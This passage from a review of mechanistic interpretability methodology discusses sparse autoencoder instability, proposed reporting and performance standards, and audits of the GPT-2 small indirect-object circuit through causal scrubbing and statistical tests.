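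Linear maps gave more sensible results, and their scores rose roughly in line with the model's ability during training. Sutter and colleagues found this suggestive but couldn't give a formal reason to prefer linear maps. Some models may also store information non-linearly, which a linear map could miss. Linearity is therefore an identification assumption, one that helps the data single out one causal conclusion. A guideline can require researchers to state this assumption, but it may still be false.

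### Sparse autoencoders and random seeds

Sparse autoencoders show how hard it can be to separate noise from ambiguity. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model and text, changing only the random seed that set the starting weights. They matched each feature with a counterpart in the other autoencoder and measured the pair's cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. They counted a pair as shared if the similarity was at least 0.7 for both the weights that detect the feature and the weights that write it back into the model.

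Separate autoencoder training runs shared only 42% of their features on Pythia-160M and 30% on Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoder had 131,000 features. Across nine autoencoders trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each had no counterpart in the other eight. Many of the unshared features were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and an automatically written description of it scored 0.865 out of 1 for predicting where it would be active. A researcher who trains a single autoencoder will therefore miss features that another run would have found.

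Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper urging the field to prioritise consistent features, reported a more encouraging figure of 0.80 for Pythia-160M. This is the average similarity of all the pairs, so it isn't comparable with the 42%. If half of the pairs scored 1.0 and half scored 0.6, the average would be 0.80 but only half would count as shared. They also used an autoencoder half the size and picked the training settings that gave the most consistent results.

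Results from the two papers differ on which autoencoders are most reliable. Song and colleagues got their best results from TopK, a design that keeps only a fixed number of the strongest features for each input, while Paulo and Belrose found it less stable than an older design. The two teams worked on different parts of the models and chose their settings differently, so the question remains open.

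Song and colleagues found that common features were much more stable than rare ones. Average similarity was 0.964 for the most frequently active group and 0.514 for the least. An overall average can therefore be high even if the rare feature a researcher cares about appears in only one run.

Unstable features can still be correct. Song and colleagues built artificial data from 80 known features and trained autoencoders with room for 160. The learned features matched the true ones closely, with a similarity of 0.95, but features from separate runs had a similarity of only 0.77 to each other. Because of the spare room, several learned features could fit the same true one about equally well, and each run produced a different selection.

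*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern across several models and types of autoencoder. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activations and predict the next word. Unstable features had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. They weren't just noise, though, because different runs found the same small regions of activation space but divided them into features differently. Training more autoencoders would help a researcher locate such a region, but wouldn't show which way of dividing it is right.

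Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report how stable their features are across random seeds and how many are duplicates or never activate. They also advise describing the features as one valid approximate decomposition of the activations, since other decompositions may reconstruct the activations equally well.

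## What would guidelines require of a claim?

Reporting how stable a feature is across random seeds is one of many proposed requirements. Lan and colleagues drafted guidelines for many kinds of interpretability study, and Barez and colleagues turned similar ideas into formulas. The agreement between the two papers is weak evidence for either, because Barez, Lan and Oozeer co-wrote both. Other proposals come from researchers who work on causal claims, explanations for users and models of the genome.

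None of these proposals is a complete set of rules. Lan and colleagues say they aren't trying to give specific guidelines. They offer their lists as examples for the field to debate. Barez and colleagues call such discussions "largely conceptual", but describe their own framework as only a starting point.

The proposals also mix two kinds of requirement. Some are reporting requirements, which researchers meet by publishing certain information or test results, whatever the results are. An example is "say what happens when you ablate random heads." Others are performance requirements, which researchers meet only if the result is good enough, such as "the circuit must matter more than random heads." It isn't always clear which kind is intended, so it can be hard to tell whether a study with a poor score has broken a guideline.

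### Matching the claim to the evidence

One requirement that is easy to meet is that the wording of a claim should fit the experiment behind it. Joshi and colleagues apply this to their three rungs of association, intervention and counterfactual. In the Mary and John example, a successful probe supports only a claim about what information is present, and ablating a head supports only a claim about the average effect over the prompts tested. Neither experiment shows that the model would have answered "John" for a particular sentence if it hadn't noticed the repetition.

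A researcher can test that last claim by rerunning the same sentence with a head disabled, but disabling the head may also remove other information or leave the model with another way of noticing the repetition. Joshi and colleagues think researchers largely can't verify claims of this kind without carefully controlled data.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) say that every paper's abstract should state unambiguously whether the paper claims a cause or only an association.

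Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) ask for a precise definition of what an explanation is for and who will use it. Their paper, *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, covers the wider field of explaining AI outputs to users, developers and other people affected by them. They used a language model to check 617 papers from leading machine-learning conferences and found a formal definition of the paper's goal in only 11%. This figure is rough, because the model's answers matched the researchers' on only 88% of a sample of 25.

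### Stating the assumptions

Lin and Liu's main complaint is that researchers report a validation score as though it settled a causal question. A patching score shows how much the output changed. To conclude that the patched component causes the behaviour in a normal run, the researcher must also assume that the patch didn't activate a pathway the model normally leaves unused. The score alone doesn't show whether that assumption is true. Lin and Liu find similar gaps in other methods:

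| Method | Usual evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | Change in the logit difference | The effect may travel through a dormant or parallel pathway |
| Steering with a sparse autoencoder feature | Change in behaviour | The feature may split into simpler ones, or another dictionary may fit as well |
| Causal abstraction | How well the network matches a simpler model | The search for a match may have produced a spurious one |
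| Probing followed by ablation | Change in the output | If nothing changes, the information may be spread across other components |

They propose a disclosure rule with five parts, modelled on economics, where researchers normally state the assumptions behind a causal estimate:

1. The abstract says whether the paper makes a causal claim or a claim of association.
2. If the claim is causal, the authors name the strategy that supports it.
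3. A numbered section lists each assumption, why it is plausible and what evidence supports it.
4. For each core assumption, the authors test it, show how the conclusions change if it is false, or say what finding would count against it.
5. The authors discuss what happens to their conclusions if the key assumptions fail.

This is almost entirely a reporting rule. A paper could comply without a new experiment, because stating what would count against an assumption is enough for part 4. Lin and Liu aren't fully consistent about how much they want. In their introduction, they ask authors to test or stress at least one core assumption, while their full rule covers every core assumption but requires less for each.

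Lin and Liu illustrate the rule with the indirect-object circuit. Under it, Wang and colleagues would have had to state three assumptions: that the circuit includes every pathway for the task, that patching doesn't activate parallel circuits, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour. Lin and Liu complain that the original paper never addressed parallel pathways. The complaint is partly unfair, because Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and published a completeness test that their circuit did badly on. A numbered section could still have helped, because they would have had to say what an incomplete circuit meant for the three-step algorithm.

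### How often do papers state their assumptions?

Lin and Liu hand-picked ten well-known papers, and one person classified them all. None had a section devoted to identification assumptions, though six discussed some assumptions and four stated none. Five papers treated a validation score as causal support, three partly separated the two, and two kept them apart. The main contribution of those last two papers was a critique of existing methods.

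The coding is debatable even for these ten. The coder recorded that the indirect-object paper had no test that could have proved its explanation wrong. But Wang and colleagues predicted which sentences would make the model fail, and they searched for the sets of heads on which their circuit matched the model worst. Either test could have produced evidence against their explanation, and the search did produce some.

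In a larger audit, two people independently coded 30 papers for whether they substituted a validation score for an assumption. The count was 19 when the coders' disagreements were resolved in the papers' favor and 26 when they were resolved against them. By the more lenient count, all six sparse autoencoder papers made the substitution, but only two of the seven activation patching papers did. Lin and Liu suggest that published work on how patching can mislead has made researchers who use it more careful, though the groups are very small.

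Cohen's kappa measures agreement between coders on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. It was 0.43 for the substitution question and 0.26 for whether a paper disclosed its assumptions. A later recoding agreed less with the benefit-of-the-doubt results, with kappas of 0.25 and 0.08.

Lin and Liu regard as robust their finding that none of the 30 papers had a dedicated section on assumptions. However, the coders saw only the title, abstract and basic publication details, and an abstract can't show which sections a paper contains. Only the ten-paper audit, which included the main text, supports the finding. Papers without a dedicated section may still discuss their assumptions, as six did in part.

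They also argue that the low agreement strengthens their case, because it shows that papers don't state assumptions clearly enough for readers to recognise them. The low agreement could equally mean that the coding rules were vague. The coders disagreed over whether informal remarks about limitations count as disclosure, and anyone enforcing the rule would face the same question.

### Testing a circuit

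Lan and colleagues list four criteria for a claim that a circuit carries out a behaviour:

- Behaviour preservation: when only the circuit does the work, the model still performs the task almost as before, within a tolerance fixed in advance.
- Localisation: changing the circuit reproduces the effect, and changing other parts of the model doesn't.
- Minimality: the circuit contains nothing that researchers could remove without a loss larger than the tolerance.
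- Robustness to distribution shift: the explanation still holds on data unlike the data used to find it.

Whether the indirect-object circuit passes depends on details that the criteria don't specify. It kept 87% of the model's logit difference, so it preserves behaviour if the tolerance is 15% but not if it is 10%. It does reasonably well on localisation if we consider only attention heads, but fails if the MLP layers count as outside the circuit, because the model can't do the task without them.

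Lan and colleagues also write minimality as a formula. For every component k in a circuit C,

F(C without k) > F(C)

where F has to measure the mismatch between circuit and model for the inequality to make sense. The formula has trouble with backups. If either of two heads can copy the name, removing just one leaves the mismatch unchanged, so neither head passes. Dropping one of them would make the circuit minimal, but the circuit would then omit a backup that the model really has. Wang and colleagues avoided this by removing other heads first and then checking whether each remaining head mattered.

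Barez and colleagues group their tests under five headings:

- attribution faithfulness (whether a tool's importance scores match the effects of real interventions)
- completeness
- stability
- causal validity
- human interpretability

Five of their measures are described below in words, with invented numbers. A "score" is an average over prompts, and an "effect" is how much ablating the circuit changes the score.

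| Measure | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | 1 − (score with the circuit ablated / normal score) | 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8 |
| Sufficiency | Score with everything else ablated / normal score | 2.4/3.0 = 0.8 |
| Specificity | Size of effect on the target task / total size of effects on target and control tasks | 2.4/(2.4 + 0.3 + 0.3) = 0.8 |
| Coverage | Share of prompts on which the effect reaches a chosen minimum size | 80/100 = 0.8 |
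| Cross-seed agreement | Average similarity between the results of each pair of runs | (0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.8 |

Sufficiency is essentially what Wang and colleagues called faithfulness and Lan and colleagues call behaviour preservation. Shared formulas would at least let readers see that these three names refer to much the same test.

Applying the formulas still takes judgement. Necessity and sufficiency only make sense if a score of zero means that the behaviour is gone. Suppose the score is instead accuracy on a task with two possible answers, and ablation lowers it from 95% to 50%. The model now does no better than guessing, so it has lost the whole ability, but the formula gives a necessity of only 1 − 50/95, or 0.47.

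Specificity depends on how many control tasks the researcher includes. Adding ten more controls to the example, each with an effect of 0.3, would lower specificity from 0.8 to 0.4 even though the circuit hasn't changed. Researchers can therefore compare specificity between studies only if the studies use the same controls. Coverage does not depend on the direction of the effect, so a prompt counts as covered even if ablating the circuit improves the answer.

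The formula for cross-seed agreement does not specify how to measure similarity. Two papers reported such different figures for sparse autoencoders on Pythia-160M partly because they used different measures.

Even the order of the arithmetic varies within the framework. Barez and colleagues calculate necessity and sufficiency by averaging the scores before dividing. For patching recovery, the fraction that came to 3/4 in the earlier example, they divide first and then average. The rescoring of the indirect-object circuit showed that the order can change the result considerably.

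### Comparing the circuit with random components

Suppose that ablating a circuit cuts the score from 3.0 to 0.6, as in the table, so its necessity is 0.8. Disabling that many components might badly damage the model whichever ones they are. If ablating random sets of the same size gives an average necessity of 0.7, the 0.8 is little evidence that this circuit in particular matters, but if the average is 0.05, the circuit clearly matters much more than most sets of that size.

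Barez and colleagues recommend this comparison for both necessity and sufficiency. They don't say how to draw the random sets, though the method can affect the result. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, and 26 of them are in the indirect-object circuit. A random set of 26 heads would contain about five circuit heads on average (26 × 26/144 = 4.7), so part of the damage from removing the set would come from removing those heads. Drawing only from the other 118 heads would avoid this. Researchers might also draw the random heads from the same layers as the circuit's heads, since removing a head can do more damage in some layers than in others.

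The spread of the random sets' scores matters as well as their average. If they range from 0.4 to 0.95, a circuit that scores 0.8 is unremarkable. If they all fall between 0.68 and 0.72, 0.8 is unusual, although removing that many heads at random would still do most of the damage.

A low necessity score can be misleading too. Disabling the three Name Movers lowered the logit difference by only 5% (a necessity of 0.05) because backup heads took over. Lan and colleagues therefore recommend testing several ablation patterns when a network may have redundant pathways.

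Barez and colleagues suggest comparing a method with random directions in the activations, single neurons and supervised probes, to show whether a complicated method does better than a simple one. Lan and colleagues ask researchers to randomise the model's weights or the labels and rerun the analysis. If the explanation still appears to hold, it "fails a minimum bar". This test is a performance requirement. It would catch the complex alignment maps that scored 100% on random models, but not the problem with the coset interventions.

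Lan and colleagues also want researchers to test their methods on networks whose mechanism is known before using them on networks where it isn't. One collection, InterpBench, has 86 networks with known mechanisms. Failure on these networks would be a good reason to distrust a method.

### Testing the proposed algorithm

A circuit could pass all of these tests even if the researcher is wrong about what it computes, which is why ablations couldn't settle the dispute over the algebra networks. A claim about an algorithm therefore requires further tests.

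*Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a set of axioms for what counts as a valid explanation. It treats the explanation as an approximate program. Each step should match the corresponding part of the network, and the steps should still match when combined. This is stricter than checking that a circuit gives the right output, but the match is approximate, so someone still has to decide how close it must be.

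Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, take a less formal approach and ask for claims that are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. (Barez is also an author of this paper.) They imagine a model that translates English into Spanish and must choose a gender for "the doctor". In its training data, every doctor is male and every male person mentioned is a doctor. A neuron that makes the model choose the masculine form could be detecting doctors or detecting men, and no example from the training data can show which.

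The difference matters because only the first reading would mean that the model is biased. A researcher can distinguish the two readings by testing sentences about female doctors or male nurses, for which they predict different activations. Lee and colleagues use the example to argue that reproducibility isn't enough, because both readings could hold up in repeated studies until someone tests a case where their predictions differ. Wang and colleagues ran a similar test with repeated names.

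Lee and colleagues also grade four families of methods, and none clearly meets all three standards. Sparse autoencoders get a "maybe" for falsifiability and prediction and fail on reproducibility, while probing passes on reproducibility and gets a "maybe" for the other two. The grades are their judgements of whole families, so they are weak evidence about any particular study. A sparse autoencoder study could still make a precise prediction and test it on several training runs.

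### Changing the prompts, settings and method

Lan and colleagues recommend testing findings on several prompt templates, datasets and random seeds, and using random or complete samples of the data instead of picking favourable examples. For sparse autoencoders, they also recommend checking how often a feature fails to fire when its concept is present. A feature for names beginning with M might miss "Mary" because a more specific feature has absorbed that case.

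Their criterion for robustness is stricter. It requires researchers to guarantee that an interpretation holds when the data change, which no finite number of tests can do for a large language model. It also makes no allowance for narrow claims. A claim to explain only sentences like the one about Mary and John shouldn't fail because the circuit behaves differently on computer code. It would be more reasonable to require researchers to name the range of prompts their claim covers.

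Barez and colleagues measure sensitivity to settings as the highest result minus the lowest, divided by the average. Results of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. If a fourth setting gives 0.4, the figure rises to 0.5/0.7, or 0.71. Trying more settings can widen the gap but never narrow it, so a study that tries many settings will tend to look less stable than one that tries few. A guideline that capped this figure would discourage researchers from trying more settings, while one that required them to publish every setting and result would not.

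The measure also requires a numerical result, so it can't be applied to disagreements like the one among Mahale's analysts over whether a circuit was in the early or the late layers.

This kind of testing is rare in research on genomic models. For *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods*, Zhou, Huang and Li (2026) used a language model to extract information from 3,575 papers. They found that 86% of the papers used only one interpretability method, and most reported one to three successful examples. The papers typically didn't say whether the researchers had also looked at cases that failed. One author checked 100 of the papers by hand and agreed with the language model 98% of the time.

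One study applied five methods to three models that predict where certain proteins attach to DNA. Each method ranked the positions in a DNA sequence by their importance to the prediction. The average correlation between any two methods' rankings was below 0.4, and any two methods' lists of the 20 most important positions overlapped by less than half.

Zhou and colleagues also compared the explanations with binding sites that biologists had found in experiments. On one of the models, all five methods did reasonably well for a protein with a long, distinctive binding site. For two proteins that bind in regions rich in particular DNA letters, the methods almost always pointed to the wrong place. It was still easy to find individual examples that looked right, so three good examples in a paper are very little evidence that a method is reliable.

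They compare good practice to a clinical trial, in which researchers have to report side effects as well as successes. Their proposed framework assesses whether methods agree, whether explanations reflect the model's decisions, and whether they fit the biology. An explanation can reflect the model's decisions without fitting the biology, since a model may predict correctly by using a shortcut, and an accurate explanation of that model would then point away from the true binding site. Researchers can't check most claims about language models against independent evidence in this way, because there is no record of how the model ought to complete a sentence internally. The methods tested also rank parts of the input and don't describe circuits, so their low agreement isn't an estimate of how well methods agree in circuit research.

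### Should an explanation have to help people?

The proposals disagree most about human judgement. Lan and colleagues treat it as a warning sign when a study relies mainly on people's subjective ratings, and prefer automated tests chosen in advance. Barez and colleagues make human interpretability one of their five dimensions. Moshkovitz and colleagues go further and want researchers to test an explanation with people in the setting where they would use it, or with a substitute validated for the task.

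Much of this conflict disappears once we separate people's opinions from their performance. The problem with asking people whether an explanation seems convincing is that plausible descriptions are easy to produce. Barez and colleagues suggest measuring whether an explanation helps people predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. If people predict correctly 60% of the time without the explanation and 75% with it, the explanation adds 15 percentage points. Moshkovitz and colleagues also want to measure performance on a task rather than whether people find the explanation satisfying.

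A requirement of this kind wouldn't suit every study. Moshkovitz and colleagues' five-item checklist covers definitions, falsifiable claims, faithfulness, a practical application and evaluation with users. A paper on how GPT-2 small completes "gave a drink to" has no obvious application or users, so it could fail the last two items even if its evidence were excellent. Moshkovitz and colleagues say they mainly criticize methods that promise to be useful to someone, not research that aims to understand models' internals.

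The requirement does make sense when researchers say their explanation will help someone debug or monitor a system. In a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, Moshkovitz and colleagues found that 44% didn't know how to check an explanation's quality. Nearly a quarter either hadn't checked whether their explanations were faithful or had assumed they were. The survey is too small to describe the profession, but it suggests developers who use these methods often don't test them first.

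### Reporting a result or passing a test

Nobody knows where to set the thresholds for performance requirements. Lan and colleagues refer to a small, predefined tolerance but don't give a value. Barez and colleagues admit that thresholds may have no theoretical basis and that researchers will have to calibrate them. They also say that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in behaviour, so most circuits would fail a 90% threshold and pass a 60% one. Fixing the threshold before the experiment stops researchers from choosing a convenient one afterwards, but the threshold may still be wrong.

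Researchers could calibrate a threshold by scoring true and false explanations of networks whose mechanism is known, as Lan and colleagues suggest for localisation and minimality. But a threshold that separates the true explanations from the false ones well in a small artificial network may not do so in a large one.

Barez and colleagues also accept that their formulas aren't the only reasonable ones, that a method may do well on factual recall but badly on reasoning, and that running every test could require too many resources for large studies. They still want researchers to report results on all five dimensions, including unfavourable results.

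Requiring a claim to pass a test makes most sense when failure would contradict the claim. For example, a researcher who says that a circuit is minimal should have to show that it is, but one who says only that a head affects the output shouldn't have to show minimality. Similarly, a circuit should have to matter more than random sets of the same size, because otherwise readers have no reason to single it out. For most other measures, reporting the result is enough until researchers know what a good value is.

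The table lists the main requirements. "Report" means a study complies by publishing the information, and "pass" means the result must also be favorable.

| Requirement | Who asks for it | Where the proposals differ | Report or pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence that fits the claim | All, in some form | Joshi and colleagues sort claims by rung, while Lee and colleagues ask for a prediction that could fail | Pass, though narrowing the claim is enough |
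| A list of assumptions, and what follows if they fail | Lin and Liu | The other proposals don't require a dedicated section | Report |
| An intervention to support a causal claim | Lan and colleagues, Barez and colleagues, Joshi and colleagues | Lin and Liu also want the assumptions behind the intervention | Report, unless the claim is that the component is necessary or sufficient |
| Comparison with a baseline | Lan and colleagues, Barez and colleagues | The first stress randomised models and labels, the second random components and simpler methods | Pass for randomised models and labels and for random components, report for simpler methods |
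| A circuit that preserves the behaviour and has no surplus parts | Lan and colleagues | Barez and colleagues measure sufficiency but give no formula for minimality | Pass, within an unspecified tolerance |
| An algorithm that matches the network step by step | Palumbo and colleagues | The other proposals mostly test components or predictions | Pass, approximately |
| Stability across prompts, seeds and settings | Lan and colleagues, Barez and colleagues, Lee and colleagues | Barez and colleagues also want fragile findings reported | Pass for key claims, report for the rest |
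| Failed cases as well as successes | Lan and colleagues, Barez and colleagues, Zhou and colleagues | Zhou and colleagues also stress agreement between methods | Report |
| A test of whether the explanation helps people | Barez and colleagues, Moshkovitz and colleagues | Lan and colleagues warn against relying on subjective ratings | Report |

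## What does checking a study against guidelines involve?

Lan and colleagues illustrate an audit with an invented medical study. In it, clinicians want a language model to read short patient descriptions and flag possible heart attacks. Researchers run activation patching on the model and report that certain components "perform the reasoning" behind its warnings. Auditors then have to decide whether a hospital can rely on that claim.

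### The ten steps

Lan and colleagues also give a general procedure for auditing patching studies. Here are its ten steps, with what the auditors do or find in the invented study:

1. **Define the behaviour and the hypothesis.** The model should answer "urgent" when a description mentions symptoms such as chest pressure and pain radiating into the arm.
2. **Collect the materials.** The auditors record the exact version of the model, the code, the random seeds, the hardware and the test set, so that any difference in their results means something.
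3. **Check the prompts.** They read a sample of the patient descriptions and the corrupted versions. The general procedure also has them look for leakage, such as test examples that the model saw in training.
4. **Check the corruption.** The corrupted descriptions replace key symptoms with other realistic ones. They still read naturally, and the model gives fewer correct "urgent" answers.
5. **Check that the metric fits the hypothesis.** The study measures only the probability of "urgent", which turns out to be a serious mistake.
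6. **Check what the researchers patched.** The auditors retrace the search from layers to heads to word positions, and find effects where the study reported them.
7. **Establish baselines.** They run the model on clean, corrupted and patched inputs. Patching seems to restore the correct answers.
8. **Reproduce some of the results.** New seeds and equivalent prompts give effects of similar size.
9. **Vary the analysis.** The general procedure calls for other metrics, corruptions, seeds and prompts. In the story, the auditors recalculate the results with the logit difference.
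10. **Review the causal interpretation.** They decide that the hospital can't use the study yet and that the researchers must repeat it with a better metric, chosen in advance.

In the story, the auditors notice the metric only after reproducing the main results. The general procedure puts the metric check earlier because an auditor can often do it by reading the paper.

None of the procedure's ten steps compares the patched components with random ones, or the model with a randomised one, although Lan and colleagues ask for null baselines elsewhere in the same paper.

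### Why the metric matters

Suppose the model can answer "urgent", "non-urgent" or one other word. It turns its scores into probabilities by raising *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total. These numbers are invented too:

| Answer | Score before patching | Score after patching | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urgent | 1 | 2 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
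| Non-urgent | 2 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Other word | 3 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.42 |

The patch raises the probability of "urgent" from 0.09 to 0.16, but the score for "urgent" minus the score for "non-urgent" is −1 both before and after. Both labels became more likely by the same factor, at the expense of the other word. The patched component may have made the next word more likely to be a label without affecting which one, so the rise for "urgent" alone does not show that the component helps the model recognise an emergency.

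This can't happen if the model has only two possible answers. The probability of "urgent" then depends only on the difference between the two scores, so it would be 0.27 both before and after patching. Lan and colleagues don't say whether their imaginary model chooses between two labels or from a whole vocabulary, so an auditor would have to find out before objecting.

The logit difference can also be the worse choice. If the researchers had claimed that a component makes the model produce a label at all, the difference between the labels' logits would not measure that effect.

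Lan and colleagues' auditors conclude that the central claim "does not hold". This is a little too strong, because several components lose their apparent importance under the new metric but others may keep theirs. The auditors also miss that patching, even with a perfect metric, could show only that a component affects the answer, not that it performs the reasoning.

### The indirect-object circuit

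The study of the indirect object identification circuit in GPT-2 small is a better test of what an audit can find, because it is real and other researchers have re-examined it for years. Wang and colleagues claimed that 26 attention heads, in seven groups, implement a three-step algorithm to complete the Mary and John sentences.

Their study would do well on most of the ten steps. They published their code, built their sentences from 15 templates, and used corrupted prompts that kept the grammar but had three unrelated names. Their main metric was the logit difference. They also reported the heads that make the right answer less likely and the backup heads that complicate their explanation.

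Even so, an auditor would have to be careful with the definition of the behaviour. GPT-2 small gives "Mary" a higher score than "John" on 99.3% of prompts, but the average probability of the right name is only 49%. The circuit therefore explains how the model prefers one name to the other, but not why it predicts a name at all. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports an accuracy of only 79.7% for the same model, and treats this as normal. Its prompts may have been harder, or it may have counted an answer as right only if "Mary" beat every other word. An auditor who compared 99.3% with 79.7% without checking this might think one of the studies was wrong.

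The original tests gave mixed results. The faithfulness score of 87% proves little, because a cruder, less complete circuit that Wang and colleagues built for comparison did better on the same measure. On average, its logit difference was only 0.1 away from the model's, while the full circuit's was 0.46 away.

The study is weakest on step 9, varying the analysis. When Miller and colleagues ablated connections instead of whole heads, the score rose above 100%. In another check, it fell to half.

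### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a stricter way to test a proposed circuit. The researcher first writes down which paths through the model matter for the behaviour, then runs the model with the values on every other path replaced by values from a different sentence. If the researcher has identified the right paths, the model's answer should stay the same.

Variengien, one of the circuit's original authors, ran this test and reported the results in a comment on the forum LessWrong. He used sentences from the same templates with different names. When he let the MLP layers work normally, as the original study had, the circuit kept 50% of the model's logit difference. In a stricter version that preserved only the direct connections between heads inside the circuit, it kept 22%.

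He gives two reasons why these figures are so much lower than 87%. First, values from another sentence do more damage here than averages do, probably because they carry the wrong names while an average carries no particular name. Second, the original test kept or removed whole heads, so any two heads in the circuit could exchange information, even along routes outside the explanation.

Variengien reports the results as 50% ± 57 and 22% ± 64, where the ranges describe how much the result varied between sentences. With 100 sentences, the uncertainty in each average is about a tenth as large, or roughly 6 percentage points, so the results are precise enough to show that 50% is well below 87%. The wide variation also means that, if the results followed a bell curve, the scrubbed circuit in the 50% test would have preferred the wrong name on about a fifth of the sentences.

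Audits are also good at finding small errors. Variengien gives the same standard deviation, 2.127, for both experiments, but it fits only the first percentage range. This error doesn't affect the averages.

Variengien concluded that the explanation was worse than he had thought, but not bad enough to seriously undermine the paper's claims. His best guess was that the circuit is one of the best small sets of paths for describing the behaviour, and that many other paths also matter but have no short description. That seems reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than a reader would infer from the 87% figure.

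### Testing circuits statistically

A score of 87% or 50% is hard to judge without a point of comparison. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned the usual criteria into statistical tests and applied them to six circuits. Two came from networks built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a small program into a network's weights, so their true circuits are known. Other researchers had found the remaining four in trained networks.

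There were three strict tests:

- **Equivalence:** The circuit and the full model should each do better on about half of the inputs. The circuit fails if its share of wins is clearly outside 40–60%.
- **Independence:** After the researchers remove the circuit, the performance of what is left should be unrelated to the performance of the full model.
- **Minimality:** Every connection should matter more than a useless one would. To estimate the effect of a useless connection, the team added random paths to the circuit and removed one of the new connections at a time. They did this 10,000 times for the indirect-object circuit. A circuit fails if even one of its own connections clearly doesn't matter more than 90% of these.

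| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality | Inputs on which the circuit beat the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical by design |
| Counting the proportion of x's (Tracr) | Pass | Pass | Pass | Identical by design |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass | 3% |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail | 24% |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail | 7% |
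| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass (disputed) | 10% |

The last circuit's result for minimality is unclear because the paper is inconsistent. The circuit passed according to the main results, but according to an appendix, fewer than half of its connections stood out from the random ones.

The indirect-object circuit failed all three tests, but the result is less serious than it sounds. The equivalence test counts only how often the circuit outscores the model, not by how much. If the model scored 3.00 on every prompt and a circuit scored 2.97, the circuit would fail despite matching the model almost perfectly. A circuit that scored 10 on half of the prompts and −5 on the rest would pass, though it behaves nothing like the model.

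Having little data also makes a study more likely to pass the equivalence and independence tests, because both assume that the circuit is good unless there is enough evidence against it. By Shi and colleagues' formula, a circuit that beat the model on 2 of 10 prompts would pass the equivalence test, while one that beat it on 20 of 100 would fail. They acknowledge that they didn't study how often these two tests miss a real problem. A guideline that required such a test would also have to set a minimum sample size, or researchers could pass more easily by collecting less data.

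Shi and colleagues also ran more lenient tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. A circuit passes if it beats at least 96 of them, which gives 95% confidence that it is better than 90% of random circuits. The indirect-object circuit was more faithful than random circuits that were 90% as large as the whole model. Removing it also did more damage than removing random circuits of the same size.

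However, when the researchers ran the damage test with replacement values from prompts with other names, removing the entire model did less damage than removing the indirect-object circuit alone. This didn't happen when they replaced the values with zero. They concluded that damage alone can't show how good a circuit is.

They could also remove about 20% of the circuit's connections without making it less faithful. Together, the checks support the claim that these heads are unusually important for the task, but count against any claim that the circuit is complete or has no surplus parts. Neither causal scrubbing nor Shi and colleagues' tests provide much evidence on whether the heads follow the three-step algorithm, which is the most interesting part of the original claim.

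### Later re-examinations

The circuit has held up better in some respects than in others. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested it on variants of the original prompts and found that it generalised surprisingly well, with many of the same heads and paths involved.

He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same behavior, different mechanism*, tested how few heads can determine the model's answer. They replaced the output of a set of heads with values from a second sentence and checked whether the model then gave the second sentence's answer. They tested all 16,384 possible subsets of the 14 most influential heads, using 2,048 pairs of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the smallest set that worked at least 90% of the time had three heads. They repeated the test on five models with the same architecture, which shared a training recipe and differed only in random seed, and each needed only two heads.

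The three-head and 26-head claims are different but compatible, since a few heads near the end of the chain can carry an answer that many others helped to work out. The more important result for an auditor is that the number of heads depends on the training run and the threshold. At 95%, the models that differ only in seed no longer agree, since some need two heads and others three. In one model, the number went from two to three and back during the second half of training. An audit of one saved version of a model therefore may not apply to the next.

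*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) looked for directions in the activations, rather than heads, in six models, including GPT-2 small. In GPT-2 small, removing a small set of directions at the second "John" was enough to reduce performance almost to chance (0.52, where 0.5 is chance). In the other five models, directions had to be removed both there and at the end of the sentence. This fits Wang and colleagues' account, in which the model detects the repetition at the second "John" and uses it at the end. But the evidence is limited because the researchers tested the removals on the same sentences they used to find the directions.

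He and colleagues also worked out that the number of interventions a check requires grows with the inverse square of the distance between the success rate and the threshold. If the threshold is 90%, confirming a set of heads that works 92% of the time takes about four times as many interventions as confirming one that works 94% of the time. They tested this on seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters, registering each claim and the expected number of interventions in advance. They confirmed 220 of 223 claims about circuits, and 89% of the checks fell within the predicted range. This shows that auditors can check narrow, numerical claims about fairly large models with a predictable number of interventions. The method suits claims such as "this set of at most three heads carries the answer", but not claims such as "these heads perform the reasoning".

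### Checking the tools

An audit of a study relies on methods that may be wrong. Researchers sometimes test a new method by checking whether it recovers a published circuit, and Shi and colleagues note that earlier work had used the circuits they tested as benchmarks of this kind. Such a test can mislead when the published circuit is flawed. An algorithm that correctly left out the surplus connections in the indirect-object circuit would score worse for doing so.

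Networks with known mechanisms avoid this problem because researchers built the right answer into them. Tracr networks are the simplest kind. InterpBench's 86 networks are semi-synthetic, meaning they have known circuits but are meant to be closer to ordinary trained networks.

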